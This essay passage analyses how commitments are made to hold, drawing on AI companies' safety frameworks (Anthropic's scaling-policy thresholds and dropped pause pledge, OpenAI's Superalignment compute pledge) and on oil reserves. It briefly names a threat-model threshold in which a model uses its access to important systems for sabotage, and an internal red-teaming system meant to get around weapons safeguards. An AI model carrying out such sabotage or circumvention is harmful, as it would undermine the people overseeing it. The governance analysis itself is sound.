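The same threshold applies if the test stops working. A planner who started at 20 percent is then back at that estimate, which is above the 14 percent threshold, so the reserve should open. Opening it gives an average gain of 6, compared with 1 if it stays shut. A planner who started at 10 percent should leave it shut, because that estimate is below the threshold.

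### Thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

The best-known AI triggers are in the safety frameworks of the companies that build the models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February, has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it could:

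- significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage;
- help expert teams to make new weapons of this kind that could do far more damage than Covid-19;
- use its access to important systems for sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely;
- fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

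For AI research, the company's working threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

Under the policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it if the company relies heavily on the argument that its competitors are already creating similar risks. Although the policy is clear about who decides, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

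One reason is that models keep reaching the top of the available tests. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A trigger set at 12 hours would still work, but one set at 40 hours would require somebody to write and check much longer tasks first, which would itself take time.

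Anthropic (2026) describes the same difficulty in biology. Its models pass most quick tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, because making a weapon also takes laboratory skill. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

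Judging whether AI can do AI research is hard too. Before the February rewrite, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted in its log of policy changes that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

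A company can deal with ambiguous tests by acting when it can no longer show that a model is safe. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it introduced stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons. By February 2026 it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). This would be the right decision in the capacity example, because the planner should act at 14 percent, long before being sure. But acting on weak evidence is much easier when the response is affordable, and Anthropic could add these safeguards at reasonable cost and keep selling its models.

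### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort and hoped to solve the problem within four years. Within a year, the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total use never came close to 20 percent. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said publicly when he left that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" (Wccftech).

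OpenAI gave US senators a different account in 2024, saying that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company over several years, and that the company was still keeping it. Critics reply that the original announcement introduced one team and promised the computing power in the same sentence, and that people inside and outside OpenAI understood the pledge to be for that team.

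No published audit settles how much OpenAI delivered. The only figure for the team's share, 1 to 2 percent, comes second-hand from daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarizes a New Yorker investigation. The pledge was also vague. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20 percent each year for four years or 5 percent a year.

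Under these readings, if OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the team could have expected either 20 units a year or only 5. If the company's total then doubled, 5 units would have been 2.5 percent of it. The reported 1 to 2 percent would be below even this, but much closer to it than to the headline figure. So the evidence that the team didn't get what it was promised is fairly strong, but we can infer little from it about OpenAI's spending on other safety work.

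A better pledge would have specified the number of chip-hours for each quarter, the team that would receive them, and whether the amount would grow with the company. It would also have let an outsider inspect the usage records.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training, or delay releasing a model, if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version dropped this and promises a delay in only two situations. Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead in building a model that meets the threshold for automating research, but only for as long as it keeps that lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk and it has not yet done so itself.

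Anthropic's main reason is that one company's pause could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on and took the lead. It also argues that a company may be unable to meet some of the old requirements alone. RAND has concluded that nobody can currently secure model weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the tests were too ambiguous to support a convincing public case.

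Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the pledge was distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But the same danger exists whenever those who operate a trigger also bear the burden of the response. In the capacity example, if managers ignored half of all alarms, true and false, the plan's value would fall from 11.7 to 6.4, below the 10 from committing now.

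In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, including in deciding whether to work there or support it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Both still think Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the pledge. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company should never have published it.

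The written policy had always been weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that a later version widened this exception to cover cases where competitors crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making the commitment seem firmer than it was. The two sides therefore disagree little about what happened, and mainly about whether a pause by one company would lead others to slow down or help them catch up. No leading company had paused long enough to test this.

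Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably because they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would probably break. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new risk reports that came with them.

Later in 2026, Anthropic slowed down although no pledge clearly required it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) puts the delay at six weeks or more and reports that over 100 additional employees are moving to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same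 announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

The policy may have played some part. Earlier that month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This is weak evidence because an AI system wrote Techkoll's article from the headline and introduction of the Financial Times story.

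Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a real sacrifice. A six-week delay is short, but Amodei calls it substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can hold back voluntarily, but not that it would do so for a year or while a rival was overtaking it.

### Ways to make a promise hold

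| Means | Who can undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The legislature | Slow to pass and slow to correct |
| Escrow | Nobody, until the agreed conditions are met | Can hold only what the owner already has |
| Independent foundation | Its trustees | May depend on the company for information |
| Outside audit | The company, unless a law or contract requires the audit | The auditor can report a problem but not fix it |
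| Publicity | The company, at some cost to its reputation | Works only if people notice and care |

Law is the only one of these that can bind every company in a country, including those that made no promise. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, which makes a broken promise easier to see but doesn't generally oblige a company to pause. Amodei's November proposals would go much further and let regulators block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if they judged its risks unacceptable. Such a law would remove much of the competitive problem that Anthropic gives as its reason for dropping the pledge, at least among companies in the same country.

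In escrow, a third party holds an asset and hands it over when stated conditions are met. This would suit a pledge of computing power. A company could pay a cloud provider in advance for a fixed number of chip-hours that only its safety team could use, so managers could no longer refuse the team's requests. The provider might still fail to deliver in crunch time, so the contract would need the same protections as any other compute reserve.

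An independent foundation can hold money or voting rights and decide for itself whether the trigger has been met. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a limited form of this role. Since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic needs its approval for the reviewers it chooses. The Trust would be a stronger safeguard if it could also open a reserve of compute or staff even if the company's managers objected.

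Outside audit is most useful when the auditor can see the evidence and publish a disagreement. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that can greatly speed up research and the public version omits important information. Williams and Freund therefore think the company will mostly be reviewing itself. An outside review can still be useful without a veto. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in autumn 2026 METR criticised the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, which gave readers more information than a simple pass would have.

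Publicity is the weakest of the five, but it costs little and sometimes works. Anthropic publishes safety goals and reports its progress on them, though it doesn't promise to delay a model if it misses one. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an internal system that can get around the company's weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. The company reported meeting this goal in October, almost three months early. However, it judged the result itself, and the goal didn't require it to give up any sales. Publicity is much less likely to make a company keep a promise that costs it billions.

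### The cost of binding oneself to a mistake

A firm promise can force people to do the wrong thing. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy may have led it to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights and neglect more ordinary security. He also fears that staff who find a rule unreasonable will follow its wording and ignore its purpose. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and that can be changed when circumstances change.

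The argument for binding early is that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers with an even chance of winning a race for future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each power values every tenfold increase equally, it values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each 5,000, so both should prefer to share.

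The powers have to agree before the race is nearly over, because one with more than about a 92 percent chance of winning prefers the gamble to an equal split. AI companies could likewise promise each other computing power for safety research while none of them knows who will lead in crunch time. Each would be insuring itself against a rival reaching the most dangerous systems first with too few resources to make them safe.

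Forethought also warns that people may sign away something before they understand its value. In the 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Many sold them almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limiting such mistakes with measures such as a cap on how much anyone can commit, perhaps 10 percent of their future resources, and procedures for cancelling deals that were clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time.

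An expiry date also limits the damage, but it can weaken the promise. The side that has become stronger will demand better terms at the next negotiation, and both sides may race to improve their positions beforehand. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's summary of the paper, objects that powerful parties have often broken their agreements. Forethought accepts that a deal between great powers would need much stronger enforcement than exists today.

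The capacity example gives a rough comparison of the two dangers. A planner who must follow the alarm gains 11.7 on average if the test works, while one whose managers ignore half the alarms gains 6.4. Now suppose the test might fail unexpectedly and never sound the alarm again. If it did, the bound planner would leave the reserve shut and gain only 1, while a flexible planner who noticed the fault would open it and gain 6. Binding is still better unless the chance of such a failure exceeds about 52 percent.

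Flexibility looks good in this comparison only because the bound planner has no instructions for a broken test. A planner whose trigger includes such instructions loses much less by being bound. The promise should therefore firmly require action on an alarm but let independent experts replace the test. Managers who would have to pay for the response should not be able to change the test after seeing a result they dislike.

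### Reserves raided in quiet years and hoarded in crises

The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve has had both problems. In 2015 Congress ordered the sale of 66 million barrels to help pay for roads and public transport, and in 2016 it ordered the sale of another 25 million to help fund medical research. There was no oil emergency in either year. The country was importing less oil than it used to, so a smaller reserve may have been reasonable, but the size of the sales also suited politicians who needed money for other things.

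Officials had been much slower to use the reserve in a crisis. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the price of oil roughly doubled by October. Officials argued that the reserve was for physical shortages, not high prices. Apart from a small test sale, President George H. W. Bush released no oil until the air war against Iraq began in January 1991. When the release came, the price fell by about a third in a day, mostly because the war was going well, and buyers took only about half of the oil on offer.

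The same is likely to happen to safety reserves. In a quiet year, the manager of a late product will ask to borrow the safety team's chips, and a finance ministry will be tempted to draw on an emergency fund that nobody has used. A company or government can make this harder by publishing the size of the reserve every quarter and requiring anyone who borrows from it to replace what they took by a fixed date. Using the reserve for regular exercises and ordinary safety research also gives more people a reason to defend it.

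In a crisis, officials hold back reserves in case something worse follows, and sometimes they are right. In the capacity example, using the option after an alarm gains 44.7 more than leaving it unused. Using it in a second emergency that was certain to be severe would gain 73 more than buying late. If the planner can use the option only once before refilling the reserve, holding back makes sense only if the second emergency has at least a 61 percent chance of arriving before the refill. Refilling the reserve faster lowers that chance, so it is worth signing the contract for replacements before the first alarm.
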